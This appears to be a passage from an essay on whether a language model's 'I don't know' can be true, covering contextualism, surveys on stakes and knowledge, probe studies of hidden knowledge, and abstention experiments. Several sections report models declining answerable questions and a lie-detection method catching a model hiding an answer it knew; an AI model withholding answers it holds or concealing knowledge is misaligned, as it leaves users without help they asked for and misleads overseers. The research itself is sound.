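| "It was Sugeno" | yes | if somebody else won |

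"I don't know" is itself an assertion, so the rules of assertion apply to it. By Williamson's rule, the model may say it only if it knows that it doesn't know who won. A model that can't tell whether a confidence of 0.6 is enough for knowledge should therefore neither answer "Sugeno" nor say "I don't know".

We can measure a disclaimer's risk by scoring it like an answer. Suppose for simplicity that the model knows who won exactly when its favoured name is right and its confidence is above θ. If θ is 0.95, a model with 0.6 confidence in "Sugeno" doesn't know who won even if the name is right, so its disclaimer is certain to be true. If θ is 0.5, the disclaimer is true only if the name is wrong, which has a probability of 0.4. At this threshold, if a true statement scores one point and a false one minus one, "I don't know" has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, compared with +0.2 for "Sugeno".

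The threshold for answering, *t*, can be higher or lower than the threshold for disclaiming, θ. If *t* is 0.75 and θ is 0.5, a model with 0.6 confidence should withhold the name but should not say that it doesn't know. If *t* is 0.5 and θ is 0.95, the same model should offer the name and can truly add that it doesn't know. If DeRose's argument is right, *t* and θ are equal, and neither combination is possible.

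"I'm about 60% sure it was Sugeno" avoids the problem because its truth does not depend on θ, but it commits the model to a claim about its own confidence, which is harder to assess when different measures of confidence disagree. The number also makes it safer than "I think it was Sugeno", which Turri suggests can become a plain assertion when the stakes are high. By the knowledge rule, a plain assertion would require knowledge. "I don't know, but I think it was Sugeno" is as informative as "I think it was Sugeno", but the disclaimer makes it false if a confidence of 0.6 is enough for knowledge.

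The scoring may discourage hedged replies, which would avoid the problem. If a grader counts "I'm about 60% sure it was Sugeno" as an answer, that reply has an expected score of −0.6 when *t* is 0.75, while "I don't know" scores 0 even if it is false. Kalai and colleagues say their three categories of correct, incorrect and declining are deliberately simple, and they would like evaluations to handle replies such as "I would guess". OpenAI recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. An experimenter who only wants the model to decline could also ask it to write "Pass" instead of "I don't know".

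## What studies of human speakers show about "know"

The bank and airport cases support contextualism only if ordinary speakers react to them as contextualists do. DeRose accepts this, saying in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes that the best grounds for contextualism come from how people attribute and deny knowledge in ordinary talk. Philosophers at first relied on their own sense of whether such statements sounded right. Since about 2010, experimenters have put the cases to thousands of people, and the answers depend heavily on how the experimenters ask.

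### Bob and the bank

In the simplest design, each participant reads one of two versions of a story, which differ in how much is at stake but not in the evidence, and says whether the person in it knows something. Wesley Buckwalter, Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine, and Joshua May and colleagues all published experiments of this kind in 2010, and none found that higher stakes led people to deny knowledge rather than grant it. But an experiment can easily miss an effect. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, point out that hardly any earlier study had checked whether participants noticed the stakes, and that all the participants came from the United States.

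They therefore ran a much larger test, with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. In their story, Bob wants to skip the Friday queue at the bank and come back on Saturday. His wife says that lots of banks close on Saturdays. Bob replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version the deposit can wait, and in the other an important cheque will bounce without it. At the end of both versions, the reader learns that the bank will be open.

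After the experimenters removed the 22% of readers who had misjudged the stakes, 85% of the low-stakes readers and 82% of the high-stakes readers said that Bob's statement was true. Only Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan showed a statistically significant difference, and it was small in each. The combined sample of 3,530 was large enough to reveal a modest effect, though many of the individual sites were not. For this story, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than six points.

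The wording of the question had a bigger effect than the stakes did. When a second question asked whether Bob knows that the bank will be open, or thinks he knows but doesn't actually know, only 63% of the low-stakes readers and 58% of the high-stakes readers chose "knows". Rose and colleagues included this question because readers sometimes adopt a character's point of view. For instance, people accept the sentence "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", although bacteria cause them. Many people called Bob's "I know" true and then agreed that he didn't know. A survey about the model's disclaimer could presumably get quite different results with a similar change in wording.

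Some experiments with fixed evidence do find an effect of stakes. Chandra Sripada and Jason Stanley told people about Hannah, who is allergic to a kind of pine nut that may be in her dinner. The effect was less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the average answers in both the low-stakes and high-stakes versions were close to neutral. Shurakov (2025) reports in *The Stakes Effect* that Kathryn Francis and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found no effect where the original had found one, and an effect where it hadn't. Nat Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla, who asked people whether knowledge claims were true, also found a small effect. None of these experiments found the clear switch from "knows" to "doesn't know" that DeRose and Stanley expected.

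### How much checking knowledge takes

Ángel Pinillos instead asked people how many times Peter, a student about to hand in an English paper, has to proofread it before he knows that it contains no typos. The median answer was two when typos hardly mattered and five when they mattered a lot. Experiments of this type quite regularly find that stakes have an effect.

Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer doubt that the effect has anything to do with knowledge. The effect persists when "knows" in the question becomes "believes", "guesses" or even "hopes". They attribute it to the words "has to", which people naturally hear as asking what Peter ought to do. If so, an engraver who says that the model has to check three sources before it knows who won may only be saying how much checking she wants.

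Porter and colleagues (2024), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both designs with 17 populations in 11 countries. As Shurakov reports, they concluded that people's beliefs about the evidence needed for knowledge do not match their practice of saying who knows what. Contextualism is a theory about that practice, so Pinillos's numbers support it less than they first seem to.

### Taking back "I know"

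Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, found a much larger effect by asking people whether they would stand by a claim. Participants imagine driving past a bank with a colleague, Peter, and telling him "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", because they were there on a Saturday three weeks ago. Then their partner phones, and the call differs between three groups:

- In the neutral version, the partner asks them to water the plants and make dinner.
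- In the stakes version, an important bill is due, and it would be a disaster to find the bank closed.
- In the evidence version, another branch has stopped opening on Saturdays, and a similar sign hangs in this one, too far away to read properly.

Peter then asks whether they stand by their claim to know. Shurakov repeated this experiment with 100 people in each group and added a version in which Peter remembers the Saturday visit. In that version, participants tell their partner that Peter knows, and later say whether they stand by that. In another experiment, participants first chose between saying "I know" and "I don't know", and only those who chose "I know" went on to the phone call. The percentages show how many no longer stood by the claim.

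| Experiment | Neutral | Higher stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou, bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Dinges and Zakkou, proofreading a paper | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |
| Shurakov, "I know" | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, "Peter knows" | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, "I know", chosen by the participant | 6% | 43% | 95% |

Higher stakes made a difference of about 40 points or more in every bank experiment in the table, compared with three points in the study by Rose and colleagues. Participants in the table's experiments speak for themselves instead of judging Bob, and they see the stakes rise in the middle of the story. They also never find out whether the bank will be open, whereas Bob's readers do. This last difference would matter for a chatbot, because the user who looks up the award and says "So you did know" has learned that the chatbot was right, just as Bob's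 readers learn that he was, while the engraver who hasn't looked it up is more like the driver outside the bank. Perhaps people are more willing to say that someone knows once they have the answer themselves, but the designs differ in too many ways to tell.

Shurakov sees the results as a serious challenge to classical invariantism. An invariantist can reply that standing by a claim when being wrong would be disastrous comes close to giving a guarantee, which Turri distinguishes from an ordinary assertion. Someone who won't guarantee that the bank will be open needn't think that "I know" was false. Shurakov allows that not standing by a claim may differ from retracting it, though he thinks Dinges and Zakkou have already shown how their data count against explanations based on what a claim conveys. The reply still seems reasonable, since participants were never asked whether the original claim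 was true.

For the same reason, they can't separate contextualism from relativism. A contextualist expects people to drop the claim while allowing that it was true when they made it, whereas a relativist expects them to call it false. Markus Kneer compared the two theories for words like "tasty" and found that people's retractions fit contextualism and not MacFarlane's relativism. It would take another experiment to find out whether the same holds for "know".

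The version about Peter is the closest to the engraver's position. Peter's own stakes don't change when the partner calls, yet 61% of participants stopped standing by the claim that he knows. Subject-sensitive invariantists wouldn't expect that, unless people project their own worries onto Peter. Shurakov thinks projection could explain the result if people project a possible error they have just thought of, but finds it harder to explain how they could project stakes. In a further experiment by Dinges and Zakkou, thinking of more possible errors accounted for only part of the effect of stakes. If people treat a chatbot as they treat Peter, the engraver's stakes affect whether she will say that it knows, even if nothing is at stake for the model.

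People also disagree with one another. In his experiments, Shurakov combined each participant's answer and confidence into a score from −7 for a confident "I don't" to 7 for a confident "I do". In the first-person stakes version, the average was 0.28 and the standard deviation was 5.32, which means that most people were confident, but in opposite directions. If the conversation sets a single standard, a large share of these confident speakers are wrong about whether the driver meets it. DeRose already accepts that many speakers are wrong about "know", but the more of them there are, the less we can learn from their reactions about where the standard lies.

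For the running example, how high the standard is matters as much as whether it changes, and the evidence version is the most relevant to its height. In that version, little depends on the deposit and the driver still remembers the Saturday visit, but a report about another branch and a half-legible sign make about 95% of people give up "I know". They may by then think that the bank will probably be closed, so the result doesn't give us a figure for θ. But it hardly suggests that a 60% chance of being right is enough for knowledge in an easy conversation.

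### Possible errors and alternatives

Raising the stakes in a story usually makes readers think about what could go wrong, which may explain some of the apparent effects of stakes. Buckwalter and Schaffer explain the pine-nut results this way. Schaffer and Knobe's *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* (2012) examines the claim that "Keith knows that the bank will be open tomorrow" can seem true in one conversation and false in another. In their version of the bank case, people were less willing to say that the speaker knew the bank would be open if another character told a vivid story about a bank that had changed its hours.

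Merely mentioning a possible error seems to affect readers' judgments much less. In both versions of the story that Rose and colleagues used, Bob's wife raises the possibility that the bank will be closed, yet more than 80% of readers still accepted his claim to know. This is awkward for Lewis's Rule of Attention. Under that rule, readers who are attending to the possibility can't properly ignore it, so they could accept Bob's claim only if they thought his one visit eliminated it. The result fits better with Blome-Tillmann's rule if readers don't take the wife's remark seriously, perhaps because the story later tells them that the bank will be open. By the same reasoning, a user who reads out rival names to the model may not do much to make its disclaimer true, but one who describes how the IEEE once announced the wrong winner might.

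### What people think a speaker may assert

DeRose's other argument depends on people requiring speakers to know what they assert, and experiments have tested whether they do. John Turri reported in 2013 that most people thought a speaker shouldn't assert something false, even when she had good evidence for it. This fits a rule requiring knowledge, but it fits a rule requiring only truth equally well. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel came to the opposite conclusion in *No Knowledge Required*, and so did Kneer in a study of 1,091 people in the United States, Germany and Japan, published in 2021. Kneer found that people don't require an assertion to be known, or even true, as long as the speaker has good reasons to believe it.

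If Kneer is right, we can't infer when a model's disclaimer becomes false from when people want the model to answer. How participants interpreted "should" may explain part of the disagreement. When a speaker says something false for good reasons, she makes a mistake but nobody blames her for it, and a question about what she should have said could be about either the mistake or the blame.

### Definitions of knowledge for models

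None of these studies concerned a machine. Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, worked out what each would require of a language model, and surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agree" means 4 or 5 and "disagree" means 1 or 2.

| Definition | What a model needs in order to know that Sugeno won | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
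|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | he did win; high confidence in this and in all that follows from it; no belief that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | he did win; high confidence; a rationale that people can at least partly inspect | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as basic | the fact is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
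| Intellectual virtue | he did win; high confidence that comes only from aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Successful prediction | as for true belief, but only probably, and only for relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The third definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who would probably reject this version because it lets a model know something false. The other four require high confidence, but Fierro and colleagues don't say how high, so it is unclear whether 0.6 for Sugeno against 0.2 for Tanaka would count. They also mention an earlier proposal to use a calibrated model's probability as its justification. The model in the running example would then have a justification, but 40% of the answers it supports would be wrong.

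Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Whether it knows that platypuses are mammals depends on the definition. By the first definition it doesn't, because its beliefs conflict. By the second it does, because it could explain correctly, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals. It also knows by the last, which tolerates occasional inconsistency. If the model had said "I don't know whether platypuses are mammals", that would have been true by the first definition and false by the other two, even though its level of confidence would have been the same.

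The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while computer scientists were split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. Asked whether models can have knowledge in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes.

These percentages are rough. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and research groups, and each philosopher accounts for about two percentage points. They rated the definitions after reading about a scientist who proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, not about a model answering questions. Nearly all were academics giving a considered opinion, and an ordinary user might say something different about a chatbot's reply.

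### From "I know" to "I don't know"

Most of the experiments test claims to know, and giving up such a claim is different from denying knowledge. A driver who no longer stands by "I know the bank will be open" may still be unwilling to say "I don't know". The invariantist's difficulty was to explain why people do say "I don't know", and counting those who give up a claim doesn't show how many would say this.

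In Turri's experiment, as Shurakov describes it, participants tended to agree with a character who said that he knew something and also with one who said that he didn't, although the stakes were the same. People seem to defer to speakers about what those speakers know. This weakens any version of the bank case in which the driver says "I know" when little is at stake and "I don't know" when a lot is, because readers may be taking the driver's word both times. It also means that a survey might find wide agreement that a model's disclaimer is true just because respondents defer to the model. Users may be less inclined to defer to a machine about itself, particularly after seeing it produce the right name.

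In the experiment where participants chose their own words, 53 of 450 said "I don't know the bank will be open tomorrow" before anyone had mentioned a bill. So most people will claim knowledge based on one visit three weeks earlier, and about one in eight will say they don't know. The choice was artificial, since participants couldn't say "I think it will be open". The sentence also differs from the model's disclaimer because it includes the answer the speaker says she doesn't know.

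Dinges and Zakkou call for experiments on denials of knowledge and on stakes that fall instead of rising. For disclaimers, the most useful experiment would combine the two. Participants would say "I don't know who won" to an engraver who is waiting to cut the name. They would then learn that she only wants it for a quiz, and say whether they stand by their reply. Contextualists with a movable threshold should expect many participants to take it back if their confidence is moderate, while classical invariantists should expect the change of purpose to make no difference. Experimenters could then attribute the same replies and the same confidence to a chatbot, to see whether people judge it differently. The survey by Fierro and colleagues gives some reason to expect that they would, since 33% of philosophers and 44% of computer scientists thought that knowledge should be defined differently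 for humans and non-humans.

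## Evidence that models encode answers they say they do not know

By stipulation, the model in the running example favours "Sugeno" while saying "I don't know". It is hard to tell how often real models do this, because a disclaimer leaves no answer to check. Researchers can get around this by asking again without letting the model decline, which shows the option it favours once it has to choose. They can also use two of the measures of confidence, repeated sampling and probes. A probe may pick out the right answer even if the model never writes it.

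### Asking again without "Unknown"

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 logic items to three lighter commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each item lists premises and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. Half of the conclusions were true and half were false. When the models could answer only "true" or "false", they got 62% to 88% right, depending on the model and the dataset. When the researchers added the option "Unknown", which was never correct, the models chose it for 34.5% of the items, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average.

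The wording of the extra option had little effect on how often the models chose it. They chose "I don't know" about as often as "Unknown", and using the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" instead changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. In one reply, a model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues then took the items on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again with only "True" and "False" on offer. The models got 66.1% right. Tossing a coin would get half of them right, so the researchers correct for guessing. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share α of these items and tosses a coin on the rest. The proportion *P* that it gets right is then

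*P* = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2*P* − 1.

With *P* at 0.661, α is about 0.32. Put another way, the model gets 34 out of 100 declined items wrong, so it presumably got about 34 others right by luck, which leaves 32 that it knew. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the estimate ranges from about 5% to 67%. (With four equally tempting options, the formula would be α = (4*P* − 1)/3, and the same 66.1% would give about 55%.)

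The estimate depends on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. Other mixtures would produce the same score. In the table, an item counts as known if the model's answer is right and its confidence is above θ.

| The model's state on 100 declined items | Right when asked again | Known if θ is 0.5 | Known if θ is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain and right on 32, coin tosses on 68 | 66 | 32 | 32 |
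| certain and right on 66, certain and wrong on 34 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| calibrated confidence of 0.66 on all 100 | 66 | 66 | 0 |

Ling and colleagues describe 32% as a lower bound. It is a lower bound on the share of items on which the model leaned towards the right answer at all, but not on the share that the model knew by an engraver's standard, which could be zero.

Removing the "Unknown" option also gives the model information, much as the list "Sugeno or Pauling?" did, because it implies that the conclusion is either true or false. Suppose the model initially assigns 0.4 to "True", 0.1 to "False" and 0.5 to "Unknown". With "Unknown" ruled out, its confidence in "True" rises to 0.8. The model could therefore answer correctly when asked again, even though its confidence in that answer was below 0.5 when it declined.

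These replies are also difficult to treat as disclaimers because, in both datasets, "Unknown" is the proper label for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute. The models chose it for 85.1% of such items. When the researchers asked the models why they had chosen it for answerable items, the models said at least 94.6% of the time that the item itself was unanswerable, not that it was beyond their ability. If "Unknown" means that the premises don't settle the matter, it is false for every answerable item, however high θ is. By contrast, "I don't know who won" doesn't imply that nobody could know. Ling and colleagues suspect that training blurs this difference, because declining an unanswerable question and declining a hard one produce the same text and receive the same reward.

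The results are also weak evidence about remembered facts, because the premises contain everything a model needs to solve the items. When the researchers added "Unknown" to four-option tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning, no model chose it for more than 7.4% of the items in any test, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The Rosenblatt question is more like the knowledge tests than the logic items. The effect was also weaker in the larger Google Gemma models that the researchers tested.

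Ling and colleagues also looked for the right answers in the reasoning the models wrote before choosing "Unknown". A separate classifier found that 40.6% of these texts supported the right conclusion and 37.4% the opposite one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers accept that this does not show that the models had reached the answer before declining. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, they found that the probability of "Unknown" rises sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers, but they did not test whether the earlier layers contained "True" or "False". Their claim that the middle layers preserve the correct answer is therefore an inference, supported mostly by the answers the models gave when asked again.

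### P(True) and P(IK)

If a model can still decline, asking it repeatedly does not reliably reveal what it would otherwise answer. The models chose "Unknown" in all three further attempts for about two thirds of the items on which they had declined. To find out what else a model would answer, an experimenter needs to make it give answers and then score them.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced two influential scores. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct after proposing it. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, without reference to a particular answer. For the Rosenblatt question, the model would compute P(True) for "Michio Sugeno" and P(IK) for the question itself. The researchers trained models to predict P(IK). The predictions rose,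 as they should, when the prompt included relevant source material, but they were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

P(IK) is an imperfect check on a disclaimer because, despite its name, it predicts only whether the model will answer correctly. A P(IK) of 0.6 leaves open whether the model knows the answer, as any other confidence of 0.6 would.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) replace the single probability with a ranking. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and define a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities, including P(True), or from a probe on its activations. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than any output-based score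 does.

They tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each, about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For every question they sampled 1,000 answers and used another language model to mark them. If the reference answer was missing, they added it by hand. One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's scores were:

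| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe did better than the best output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which is how much better the probe would be if it ordered 70% of pairs correctly and the other method ordered 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

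For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it, as with "Volvo Buses". If we measure confidence by repeated sampling, the model has no confidence in that answer, so a disclaimer would be true however low θ was, but by Gekhman and colleagues' definition the model knows the answer perfectly.

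But a model can rank answers perfectly and still have low confidence in the right one. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" only 0.465. If we read this as the model's confidence, "I don't know who makes the B58" would be true even by a quiz standard of 0.5. The definition doesn't set a minimum margin between right and wrong answers, and it doesn't include θ. It measures whether the model favours the right answer, which we already assume in the running example.

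Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in that state sometimes say "I know this one", so in ordinary speech a person can count as knowing an answer without being able to produce it on demand. But they usually expect to recall the word eventually, whereas Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in a thousand attempts. On the view that knowing is a capacity to get something right, Gemma seems to have the capacity to recognise the answer but not to give it. The user who asked an open question wanted the answer, and a disclaimer would have served her better than "BMW".

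The study shows that models can encode correct answers that they don't give. It did not examine disclaimers, so it doesn't show how often a model that says "I don't know" encodes the correct answer.

### Whether the probe supplies the answer

Researchers train a probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong, so the probe might learn information that the language model doesn't encode. For example, a probe trained on questions about engineering prizes might learn that famous engineers tend to win, and pick Sugeno for that reason. The answer would then come from the probe's training rather than from the model.

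Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this.

- They removed from the training set any question that also appeared in the test, so the probe could not memorise the answers it was tested on.
- Their probe is a simple linear classifier, which has little room to work anything out for itself.
- They took the wrong answers from the model's own output. If the wrong answers had been implausible inventions, the probe might have learned only to spot what the model finds unlikely.
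- They trained it mainly on questions that the model could answer. Otherwise, it might have learned to recognise which questions the model finds easy, and not which of several answers to one question is right.

They did not test whether probes trained in other ways actually go wrong, and the precautions do not exclude every shortcut. In the Volvo example, both right answers repeat the word "Volvo" from the question and none of the wrong answers do. A rule that ranked answers higher for repeating a word from the question would also put all eight pairs in the right order, so this example proves little by itself. Such a rule can't easily explain the results as a whole, though, because it would be little help with a question about somebody's husband.

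*LUMOS* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model retains by averaging the probe's scores for correct answers. A probe that gave every answer a high score would also produce a high average. The method guards against this only indirectly, by choosing the layer where the probe best separates right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the answers to each question, because uniformly high scores would not place correct answers above wrong ones.

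A different kind of control is to remove the knowledge from the model and test whether the probe's reading changes. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. His method presents a question with candidate answers and uses the model's activations to identify which one it recognises, without needing a set of labelled truths. Across eight models, it identified the recognised answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models didn't know. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level of the unknown questions after training removed the knowledge. This drop suggests that the method was detecting knowledge in the model, not supplying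 it.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) raises a different objection, that a probe may be unnecessary. In its tests, models often gave the wrong yes-or-no verdict, but the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" still separated valid items from invalid ones well (0.887, where 1 would be perfect). The paper concludes that the knowledge was not hidden, because the output scores already reflected it. A model that answers "no" too readily can have the right information but apply the wrong cut-off. This doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues' results, because their probe also beat P(True), which likewise uses only the output. But the results for Llama suggest that output scores can come fairly close to the probe's performance.

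These controls make it credible that a model's activations can contain the right answer when the model says it doesn't know. They do not show that the model believes the answer, or that its epistemic position is strong enough for knowledge.

### Unfamiliar names

A model that encodes the right answer may say it does not know because its confidence in that answer is too low. Research on the internal causes of disclaimers suggests that the model may instead be reacting to the name in the question.

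Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, and found some features that were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, a known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-entity feature to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

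The researchers then strengthened the unknown-entity feature, which made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown things. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the known-entity feature. They also strengthened random features as a comparison. Changing these entity features affects whether the model declines, whereas a probe's output may reflect information that the model never uses.

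Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, but features that respond to familiar subjects suppress this default. If the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, the suppression may lead it to make something up. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that changing such features in Gemma works even when the model has its facts wrong, such as when it answers an Arabic prompt by placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The features seem to register familiarity with a subject, whether or not the model's answer is right.

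Suppose that the Frank Rosenblatt Award is obscure enough to activate an unknown-entity feature. The model might then say "I don't know" whether its confidence in Sugeno is 0.6 or 0.97. Asked about a Nobel Prize, it might give a name even if its confidence is only 0.3. The user could infer from the disclaimer that the award is unfamiliar to the model, but could infer much less about the model's confidence in any one name.

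A disclaimer's trigger doesn't determine whether it is true. A shop assistant who says "I don't know" to every question about obscure products will usually be right. If the model doesn't know who won, its disclaimer is true even if the unfamiliar name would have triggered it anyway. But if the model is at 0.97 and its answer comes from a reliable trace of the awards list, the disclaimer may be false by the engraver's standard as well as the quiz player's.

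The unknown-entity feature may also make the disclaimer true by blocking the model's access to the answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name in the question, and the model uses that attention to retrieve facts. If an experimenter then rephrases the question and gets "Sugeno", she has shown that the answer was stored, but not that the model could reach it when it said it did not know.

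The same study did find signs of uncertainty about particular answers. One feature in another small Gemma model was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it also responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation". It separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 73.2, where chance is 50. The researchers had excluded the questions that the model declined, so these were all cases in which it answered anyway. The model had some information about its own unreliability, but that information didn't stop it from giving wrong answers. (Whether confidence can cause a model to decline is a question for experiments that vary it directly.)

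Models can also decline for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies directions in the activations of two small models that correspond to three reasons for declining: unclear questions, gaps in the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values. Changing the activations along these directions controlled whether the models declined. The study did not check whether the answers they gave instead were correct, so it doesn't show how often the models encoded the right answer when they declined.

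A user who reads "I don't know" as a report on the model's confidence may be misreading it, even when the sentence is true. Asking for the model's best guess will tell her more about whether it favours a particular name. A correct guess shows that the model could produce the name under the new prompt, but she would still need to know how often such guesses are correct before concluding that "I don't know" was false.

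## Experiments on when models decline to answer

If a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below some standard, it should decline less often as its confidence rises. If that standard also depends on context, as contextualists say the standard for "know" does, the model should decline more often at the same confidence when the prompt asks for more care. Kumaran and colleagues tested both predictions. Later experiments, mostly on smaller models, cast doubt on the second.

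### Choosing option 5

Kumaran and colleagues took 1,000 short factual questions and gave each one four options, one of them correct. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and the researchers recorded the token probability of each choice, adjusted to match the model's track record. In the second phase, they repeated the questions and let the models reply "5" instead of choosing an option. They told the models to be very careful and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. They also recommended "5" whenever no option was clearly correct, adding that "It's better to be safe than sorry".

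GPT-4o now got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6% by choosing "5". Its confidence in the first phase, when it could not decline, helped predict which questions it would decline. An extra 0.1 of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording.

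The researchers estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. This indifference point looks like an implicit standard, though not a sharp cutoff. By this estimate, GPT-4o would decline about 70% of the time at the running example's confidence of 0.6. But the estimate is less secure than it looks, because it comes from an equation that includes more than confidence. The paper's supplement gives an equation for confidence alone, with an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871. That equation puts the indifference point at 2.746/4.871, or about 56%, and the chance of declining at 0.6 at about 46%. It is therefore unclear whether the running example falls above or below GPT-4o's standard.

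Other models seem to have quite different standards. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had an indifference point of about 38%. The four models the researchers analysed declined between 27% and 82% of the questions. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4%.

### How many of the declined answers were right

We can estimate how often GPT-4o had chosen the right option on the questions it later declined. It answered 637 of 1,000 questions correctly in the first phase, then declined 566 and answered 300 correctly in the second. If each question it answered in the second phase received the same grade as in the first, the other 337 correct first-phase answers were to questions it later declined, about 60% of that group. Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing among four options with (4*P* − 1)/3, where *P* is the proportion correct,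 lowers the estimate to about 46%.

The assumption about grades is only roughly true. GPT-4o's first choice was still its top choice among the four real options in 82% of second-phase trials, and in a higher share of the trials where it answered. So it changed its answer on at most 18% of the 434 questions it answered, or about 78. If every change had been from wrong to right, GPT-4o would have been right the first time on 73% of the questions it declined. If every change had been from right to wrong, the figure would be 46%, before any correction for guessing.

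GPT-4o was not very selective about which answers it withheld. About 69% of the answers it gave were right, compared with roughly 60% of those it withheld. A strict cut-off on its token confidence would have separated right from wrong answers much better, since on the calibration questions that confidence scored 0.90 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

GPT-4o declined by choosing a digit, under a prompt that encouraged caution and suggested that some questions were faulty. The digit may have meant something closer to "None of these is clearly right" than to "I don't know", so we can't conclude that the model said it didn't know and yet knew the answer nearly half the time. The options also made the questions easier, since the alternatives to Sugeno included Linus Pauling and the Golden Gate. And as in Ling and colleagues' experiment, the corrected figure doesn't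 show how many of the answers the model held firmly enough for an engraver to rely on.

Results for open questions differ greatly. Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the set Kumaran and colleagues drew their questions from, in their original form without answer options. With no instructions about scoring, the model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. When they told it that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess, it declined just 1.5% and got 21.8% right. It therefore answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. If the grades on the questions it had already answered stayed the same, about 9% of its new guesses were right. For the other 91%, "I don't know" would have been true on any theory, because the model's best guess was wrong.

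### Turning confidence up and down

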